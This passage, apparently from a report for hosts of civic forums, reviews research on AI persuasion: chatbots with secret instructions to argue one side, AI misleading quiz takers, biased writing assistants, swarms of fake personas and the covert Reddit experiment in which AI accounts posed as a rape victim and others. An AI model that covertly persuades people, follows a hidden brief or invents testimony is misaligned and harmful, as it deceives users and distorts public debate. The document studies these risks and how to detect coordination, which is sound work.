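Claude was better than human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers. When it did each half the time, quiz takers scored slightly below the 70.2 percent that people got working alone. Claude's lead over human persuaders in getting people to choose the assigned answer was larger when that answer was wrong (10.3 percentage points) than when it was right (3.5). If the lead had come from better reasoning about the questions, it should have been much larger for right answers. The lead on right answers may have been smaller partly because people already agreed with human persuaders about 85 percent of the time on them, which left Claude less room to do better.

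The truth was still an advantage, as people chose the wrong answer less than half the time even when Claude argued for it. They also became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, the share of its suggestions they followed fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first.

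Quiz takers learned to discount a misleading partner, but participants in the policy experiments barely noticed false claims. The quiz takers often knew something about the answer already and lost money if they were wrong. Someone reading about the legal details of a planning policy for the first time has neither that knowledge nor money at stake. This suggests that residents will be better able to resist an agent's arguments about the traffic they see every day than its arguments about the rules for compulsory purchase.

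A host who wants to know whether an agent helps residents to reason would have to measure that separately. The host could compare the residents' Deliberative Reason Index before and after the discussion, as researchers have done for citizens' assemblies. An agent could raise support for the bypass by 13 points and leave the index unchanged if people came to favour the road without connecting it any better to what they care about.

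### Donations and fading effects

People can say they support something without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of participants who donated anything was six percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser.

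Still, the canvassers did not usually work by text or ask for such small sums. The experiment shows that the AI could influence what people did as well as what they said, at least when so little money was at stake. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and found no detectable effect of either kind of conversation on how much they donated.

The effects on attitudes also faded, but not completely. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead was now 1.5 points. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not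 this follow-up.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument that the remaining 1.9 points reflect a real change of mind, but we can't tell from it how much of the original 12.9 was a real change that later wore off. A 1.9-point shift in average attitude also doesn't mean that 1.9 percent of people changed sides, because many may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale.

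Most of the fading may happen early. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, about the same as in the voter study. A campaign that wanted to influence a vote would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before it, or to keep repeating them. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations about the same issue add up. The quiz takers' growing resistance suggests they might not, at least if people catch the agent being wrong.

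### Paid strangers at a keyboard

All these experiments took place in writing. Face to face, a canvasser can also use her voice and expression, and people can see that she made the effort to come. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages, so human persuaders might gain less from meeting people than one would expect. No experiment has yet compared the debaters or canvassers, working face to face, with an AI.

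Persuasion also extends beyond a single conversation to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole community takes for granted (Linch, 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. On a town forum, residents may believe someone arguing against the agent simply because she taught their children. An agent that has answered residents' planning questions for a year might also earn some trust.

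The participants had signed up for paid online surveys. The AI was tested under its best conditions, with a quarter of an hour of each person's attention and no competing messages. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. Researchers have begun to test persuasion under more ordinary conditions, including in an eight-week field experiment.

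## Estimating how much influence reaches ordinary life

Everyone in a persuasion experiment talks to the persuader, but in a real town, most residents will never exchange a word with the agent that argues for the bypass. To estimate its total influence, a host needs to know how many people have a persuasive exchange with it, how far the exchange moves them, and how much of the effect lasts:

*average shift in the public = share who have a persuasive exchange × average shift among them × share of that shift that remains*

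In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI moved agreement by 12.9 points out of 100, of which 1.9 remained after ten months. If 5 percent of a town's adults had a conversation like that, average agreement among the town's adults would rise by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points. Ten months later, 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points, would remain. For the average to be a full point higher after ten months, more than half the adults would have to talk to the agent.

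Doubling the number of people who talk to the agent raises the total as much as doubling its persuasiveness, though most research has focused on persuasiveness. The formula leaves out the possibility that residents will repeat the agent's arguments to their neighbours, which would increase the total, and that the bypass's opponents will run their own agent, which would reduce it.

### An assistant with a hidden brief

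*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often everyday use leads to a persuasive exchange. The researchers built a chatbot platform that was much like ChatGPT but ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the platform, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their trust in it rose slightly during this period.

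The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. In this stealth persuasion, the chatbot could slip one or two sentences on basic income into conversations about other things, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the chatbot without those instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but during the final survey they had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

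| Compared with people who got no persuasion | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to basic income (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in ratings that the chatbot was "trying to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

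For the yes-or-no item, Velez and colleagues counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of stealth persuasion ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so stealth persuasion may have changed no votes. The interval for the overt conversation was 16.9 to 24.9 points.

The tenfold difference in attitudes comes from a comparison that somewhat favors overt persuasion, because participants in the overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, while many in the stealth group had last read an argument about basic income days or weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. If the effect of the overt conversation faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 experiments, to roughly 40 percent of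 its original size after a month, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the stealth effect.

### Why so little persuasion got through

Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone in the stealth group to come across basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They made these changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

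The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income because people mostly talked about other things. The researchers had chosen the topic partly because it relates to many everyday subjects, but only 1.8 percent of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5 percent about everyday money and work. Other political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer chances, since immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 percent. Even when a participant wrote something that could have led to basic income, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 11 percent of cases.

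However, reach explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people who actually received an argument:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

That is about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the total effect, and the weakness of each exposure cut it by another factor of five. Each stealth conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat, and they appeared while the person was trying to do something else. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but the extra conversations did not seem to increase the effect on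 them.

A pilot on the same platform suggests that the main obstacle was getting people onto the subject and keeping them there, rather than secrecy. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as eight weeks of stealth persuasion on basic income. A hidden slant can evidently work when people are already paying attention to the subject.

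A company could instruct its chatbot to raise politics more often or argue harder, but might lose users. Even with the restrained instructions, participants in the stealth group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it, by about 0.11 standard deviations each. They did not use it less during the study, when they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

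The experiment probably overstates some effects and understates others. Attitudes to basic income should be easier to change than attitudes to abortion, and the payments and added features created extra opportunities to influence participants. But participants knew they might see persuasive material, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. An agent on a town forum also has an easier task than a general assistant, because residents who open a thread about the bypass have already chosen the subject and the agent only needs to hold their attention.

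### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI agents to text with voters. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and an agent takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, a company that sells such agents, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026. Some candidates adopted the technology reluctantly. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, said in CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that he was "personally pretty against AI" but saw the texts as another way to make people feel heard. The agents also record what voters care about, so a campaign may find them useful even if they persuade nobody.

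Reply rates are low. In April, before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The vendor Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean long conversations with 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients.

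Using these rates in the formula, if all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had moved as far as participants in the laboratory, average agreement among the 1.1 million would have risen by about 0.12 points. That estimate is too high, because some replies were probably only a word or two, and opinions of candidates move less than opinions of policies. If those who replied had moved 3 points, about the most that chatbots moved US voters in the 2024 election experiment, the average would have risen by about 0.03 points.

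We also don't know whether the texts won any votes. The campaigns and vendors counted replies, but to measure persuasion they would have needed a randomly chosen group of voters who got no texts. Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that clients were reluctant to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly because they did not know how voters would react.

The texts may also put people off. One Ohio voter told NPR that she received up to five political texts a day, felt "super, super annoyed" and could not tell who was behind them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion forces people to see the messages and ignores whether they regard such outreach as legitimate. Voters who don't regard it as legitimate can delete the text, and some may think less of the candidate.

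The cost of reaching people also limits how much money an AI campaign saves. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of 25 to 52 percent would matter to a campaign, but it is modest given that AI can write a reply for almost nothing.

### The dispute over missing effects

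Tadepalli asks why nobody can see the results if AI can out-argue champion debaters and any campaign can buy it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Covert foreign campaigns that used ChatGPT have also mostly failed to find an audience.

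This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a half-point gain in the other. Most of the money also went on advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections, whereas AI's lead over humans in the laboratory was in conversation.

The two bodies of evidence appear compatible under the formula. If about 1 or 2 percent of people reply, an agent as persuasive as those in the laboratory would move the average opinion of everyone it texted by one or two tenths of a point, which is too little for an election poll to detect. Tadepalli gives a similar explanation and adds that participants in experiments tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

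Velez and colleagues note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If conversations with an agent changed the votes of 3 percent of the 10,000 Wisconsin voters who replied, that would be 300 votes, enough to decide some local races but not Taylor's, which she won easily.

Larger effects may also come later. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI's ability to manipulate and influence people is within the human range today but could soon go well beyond it. Better arguments alone would have a limited effect on a texting campaign, since an agent twice as persuasive would turn 0.12 points into 0.24. But Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasion. An agent that got better at these would reach more people and keep them engaged for longer, which are the areas where current agents fall short.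 The midterm figures neither support nor refute this forecast.

Researchers may also have been measuring the wrong outcome. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations, which lasted seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

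The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Telling the AI to provide information worked well for changing attitudes but produced fewer signatures than any of the other seven strategies. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while it prompted action mainly among existing supporters. Fifteen and eight are few data points for estimating a correlation, so the experiments may have missed some relationship. But the results suggest that an agent could get existing supporters to act without changing the opinions that polls record.

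In the bypass case, a survey might therefore show no change in residents' views while the agent filled the consultation with signatures from people who had always wanted the road. The host would have to count signatures as well as opinions. Still, the petition experiments paid people for their attention, and signing takes little effort. Ordinary campaign texts increase turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues themselves suspect that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour is getting people to engage at all.

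### Assistants that suggest opinions

The obstacle is much lower when people come to the AI for help. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans say they use chatbots to learn about elections. The Higher Ground Institute, a group that promotes AI in progressive campaigns, presented polling in *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) that found 15 percent of voters planned to ask a chatbot about candidates.

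These figures count people rather than conversations, so they can be consistent with Anthropic's finding, cited by Velez and colleagues, that elections and voting made up only 0.51 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one about elections about every 20 weeks, and one is enough to count as a user in a survey.

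With this kind of reach, a slight slant could shift overall opinion as much as a persuasive texting campaign. If 15 percent of voters consulted a chatbot that moved them by one point on average, overall opinion would shift by 0.15 points. A texting campaign that moved the people it reached by 12.9 points would need long conversations with about 1.2 percent of all voters to have the same effect.

A writing assistant can influence people even when nobody asks it for an opinion. For example, a resident might start a comment on the bypass and accept the software's suggested ending to her sentence because it saves time. She chose the subject herself, so the assistant doesn't need an opportunity to bring it up, unlike the chatbot in the stealth experiment.

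In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant set up to suggest text either for or against social media. The assistant's side affected the opinions in the posts, according to independent judges, and the views the writers reported in a survey afterwards.

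In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) extended this to other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so something about writing with the assistant seems to have mattered too.

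Both studies measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so they can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it grows with months of use. The social media pilot by Velez and colleagues offers a rough comparison, though it tested a chatbot, not a writing assistant. Its effect of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 after three weeks and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 until the eighth. By the ninth week it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. One change in belief lasted longer than most, with participants who had used the favourable version still less likely after eight weeks to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. A real assistant would keep making suggestions, however, so its effect might not fade in the same way.

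A writing assistant can also influence people who never use it. If it suggests writing that a bypass "would finally give families on Mill Street some peace", and a resident keeps the phrase, her neighbours will read it as her opinion. They may give it more weight than the same words from an agent labelled as AI. If two hundred residents accept similar suggestions, the council will receive two hundred comments from real people that lean the same way.

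## Recognising hidden agents and manufactured agreement

Manufactured agreement, which researchers call "synthetic consensus", is the false appearance that many independent people hold a view. Hidden agents could create it by sending a council two hundred similar comments without any residents taking part. Comments can also be similar because residents used the same writing assistant, in which case the council has still heard from two hundred residents. A host who suspects manufactured agreement therefore needs to know how many separate judgements the comments contain and how many citizens made them.

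### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose residents estimate how many lorries use Mill Street each day, and their errors have a standard deviation of 300 lorries. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out in the average, as with the guesses about the bus. The average of 1,000 estimates then has a standard deviation of about 9.5 lorries (300 ÷ √1,000).

Shared errors don't cancel. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, *r*, the variance of their average is the variance of a single estimate multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. For independent estimates, the multiplier is just 1 divided by their number. Setting the two equal shows how many independent voices the crowd is worth:

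*effective number of voices = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

For 1,000 accounts whose errors correlate at 0.9, this is 1,000 ÷ 900.1, or about 1.1. The standard deviation of their average is about 285 lorries, so the average is hardly better than one resident's guess. Adding accounts would not help, because this number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 people's guesses are worth about ten independent ones.

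Fake accounts also drown out real evidence. If the host adds the 1,000 accounts to a group of fifty independent residents and gives every estimate equal weight, the average carries only as much information as about 1.2 independent estimates, down from fifty. This assumes the accounts' errors are unrelated to the residents'.

The formula concerns correlated errors, not shared opinions. If two residents count lorries on different days and both get about 900, they probably agree because there are about 900 lorries. Two accounts that took the figure from the same prompt would agree even if it were wrong. A host rarely knows *r*, and an operator may have chosen the figure because it helps the case for the bypass. If so, counting the accounts as even 1.1 voices gives them too much weight.

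Support has to be counted differently, by the number of real residents who hold a view. If the council wants to know how many residents favour the bypass, it should exclude 1,000 fake accounts but count all 200 residents who formed their view from the same newspaper.

### Coordinated groups of AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could make one operator look like a diverse crowd. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The definition also requires that the agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

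The scripted bots of the 2010s could do little of this, and even campaigns with human staff had limited reach. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't attribute this entirely to technical limits, since the agency also wanted to spread distrust. But they think AI could remove the limits on cost and speed.

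A swarm could fake agreement by posting the same story in many separate communities, worded to suit each one, and liking the posts to make them look popular. In the bypass case, the parents' group, the cyclists' forum and the shopkeepers' page might each hear from apparent members who said they now supported the road. Residents would reasonably find that more convincing than agreement within one group, because people with such different interests seem unlikely to make the same mistakes. Some would then repeat the claim themselves, adding genuine support to it.

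Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues do not document a case in which a swarm with all five features changed public opinion. They call the harms they describe conditional, and expect them mainly where platforms reward coordinated messaging and do little to check where it comes from. As evidence of what has already happened, they cite fabricated news outlets, deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory findings that AI can shift beliefs. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit and appears to be aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models.

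On some platforms, such as Moltbook, it is already normal for one owner to have many accounts. These accounts are a swarm only if they also work towards a shared objective and adapt as they go.

### Conforming to several agents at once

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people sometimes went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Similar experiments with machines have had mixed results. The review of earlier work in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one version with robots that found no significant conformity and another that found people did conform. In a third study, children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

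In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), just over 90 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five language-model agents. One issue was whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads. The agents took the participant's side on one issue and opposed it on the other. Everyone knew that the agents were AI, and all three versions presented the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed.

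Three agents that disagreed with a participant moved the participant's opinion towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With a single opposing agent, opinions moved 0.16 points the other way. Five agents did not persuade people more than three. Participants also felt more pressure to agree with a group, rating it 3.75 out of 7 with five opposing agents and 2.94 with one. But participants did not report relying more on the group as a source of information, which fits the design, since the extra agents added no new arguments.

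The experiment was small, and the difference in opinion change appeared on only one of the two issues. The people who talked with five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and Song and colleagues found younger participants more susceptible to groups of agents. The comparison between one and three agents is more reliable because those groups had almost the same average age. It suggests that dividing an argument among several speakers can make it more persuasive even when people know the speakers are machines. Invented neighbours might have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

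Simpler signals of approval may do little. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from either an apparently human account or a labelled bot. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make recipients more active. When the bot said it had picked the winner by lottery, recipients posted less than people who got no award, although the researchers did not correct this result for multiple comparisons. A single award is a much weaker signal than a crowd's approval, and Oda and colleagues caution that people may be less resistant to agents that simulate conversation.

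### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there from 34 accounts. The forum's moderators later released an archive of 1,532 comments, but The Decoder reports a total of 1,783.

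In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) describe three versions of the system. The first wrote generic replies. The second tailored replies to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which other models had inferred from their earlier posts. The third used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, and a judge model chose one.

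The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) claimed that the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The human commenters were ordinary forum users who chose where to reply, so, unlike the experiments with debaters and canvassers, this was not a controlled comparison with people doing the same task. A delta also records what a poster said at the time, which may differ from what she believed a month later, and nobody could be sure that every poster was human.

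The AI also had an advantage over honest commenters because it could invent a biography. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the released comments and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Any lead over human commenters may therefore come from false testimony as well as better arguments.

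The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent, impersonated others and broken the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. Profiling users raised a separate privacy problem. The researchers also falsely told the models that users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the experiment had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

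The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They have a fair point that covert persuasion is hard to study, but that does not explain why they needed to invent a rape victim. Checking each comment for harm also did not respect the forum members' right to decide whether to take part.

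The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in April. The lead researcher received a formal warning, but the university initially declined to suppress publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers*. The researchers apologised and took the draft offline.

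An agent can be useful in a discussion without hiding that it is AI. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found that a bot widened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as AI.

### Covert campaigns in 2026

The campaigns that investigators exposed in 2026 relied more on false sources than on swarms of agents. In October, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two of them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. The local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for and did much of the centre's published research in good faith.

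The campaign's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. They also used it for office work, such as writing updates for their bosses, as Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

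The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Unlike the comments, the articles had the existing audience and credibility of the outlets that published them.

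OpenAI exposed two similar campaigns that year. In June it described accounts, probably from China, that wrote comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices in the US. The concern was real, but OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. In August it banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles under the experts' names were copied from elsewhere, and that OpenAI's models had not written the site's content.

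OpenAI said that the October operations closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. People still ran them, so they do not confirm the forecast about autonomous swarms, but it could still be right. OpenAI can investigate only operators who use its own models, and the most careful operators may escape notice. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better but says it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion.

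A fake video from the US midterms shows how chatbots can turn one false source into several. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for using fake whistleblowers.

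By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when asked about it. The sources AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation. New claims often have no reliable reporting yet, a gap researchers call a data void. The Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or just benefited from them.

A cautious voter who saw the video and checked it with two chatbots would have had only one source, though she might have counted three, because the chatbots had no evidence of their own. When a claim is a few hours old, she would do better to check who first made it and whether anyone has confirmed it independently. Chatbot companies could help by warning users when information is scarce or poorly sourced.

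### Why single posts reveal little

Many people try to spot a hidden agent by its style, which worked better when bots were repetitive. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of cases.

Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many people, because most accounts on a typical forum are not hidden agents. Suppose 40 of a forum's 2,000 accounts are hidden agents and the rest are human. A detector that catches 90 percent of the agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human accounts would flag 36 agents and 98 people, so nearly three-quarters of the accounts it flags would be human.

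A host can't tell from the wording alone whether there is a citizen behind an account or whether several accounts have the same operator, even with a perfect detector of AI text. A resident who isn't confident in English may ask a chatbot to polish her comment, and the opinion is still hers. A paid campaigner can write every word himself under twenty invented names.

### What coordination reveals

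Investigators can learn more by comparing accounts. Schroeder and colleagues explain that investigators look for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. For example, if a forum has 200 threads in a month and two accounts each comment on 20 of them at random, they should have about two threads in common (20 × 20 ÷ 200). An overlap of 15 would be very unlikely by chance. But the two accounts may share an interest in a subject such as road traffic, so the host should check whether known residents who follow the same subject overlap as much.

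Timing can add to the evidence. Two accounts might reply to the same post within seconds of each other once by chance, but if they do so in thread after thread, at different times of day, they probably share a schedule or an operator.

When comparing what accounts write, shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common source than shared facts. If the council's study gives a figure of 900 lorries and forty accounts cite 900, they may all have read the study. But if all forty cite 960, they almost certainly didn't misread it independently. They may share an operator or have copied the same leaflet. Either way, the host should treat the figure as one claim, and can ask where it came from before accusing anyone.

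These methods detect coordination, which is not always deceptive. A residents' association may send its members a template letter after a meeting, and 200 of them may post it within the hour. The letters all make the same argument, so they are weak evidence about lorries, but they do express the support of 200 people. Schroeder and colleagues consider genuine grassroots campaigns a serious difficulty for detection because these also come in bursts. They also expect operators to adapt, so accounts that show no obvious coordination are not necessarily independent.

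### False accusations and defences

If the host wrongly labels a resident a bot, she may lose her say in the debate, and others may stop posting for fear of the same treatment. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could discredit opponents by accusing them of being bots. Some operators of fake accounts may welcome exposure, because it makes participants doubt one another. If supporters of the bypass learn that a few opposing accounts were fake, they may dismiss all the objectors.

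A host can therefore match the response to the evidence. A suspicious pattern may justify a private question to the account holder, or a temporary pause in promoting the posts. A ban or a public accusation needs more evidence, ideally of several kinds and reviewed by a second person. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour and to have a process for correcting mistakes. They also recommend public audits of detection systems, because a government or company could use an unaccountable system against critics.

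Other defences make fake accounts less useful without requiring the host to identify them. In a consultation, officials can group comments by argument and check each factual claim once, however many people repeat it. To find out how many residents support the bypass, they can survey a random sample instead of counting posts. Fake accounts can't join a sample drawn from the town's list of residents. The forum can also stop using likes to rank posts, which would remove one easy way of making a view look popular.

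Platforms can make manipulation less profitable. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share advertising revenue, and that they publish audited figures on bot traffic. They also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts from accounts that look coordinated and let users hide them. However, operators could sabotage the shields by falsely reporting their opponents. Stronger identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, but would somewhat disadvantage people who need anonymity.

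The riskiest proposal is to answer a swarm with labelled defensive agents. Schroeder and colleagues would allow this only after investigators had verified the manipulation and under independent oversight, because a government could use the same agents to suppress dissent. Too many defensive agents could also crowd out the people they are meant to protect. On a town forum, one pinned correction from a named official would usually be enough.

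## Choosing a role: mediator or delegate

The host of a town forum has to decide what job to give each agent, even if every agent is labeled and has a known operator. A mediator could draft a statement about the bypass that most residents would accept. Residents could instead send delegate agents to take part in the discussion for them. In either role, an agent puts people's views into words, and it can misstate them without anyone noticing.

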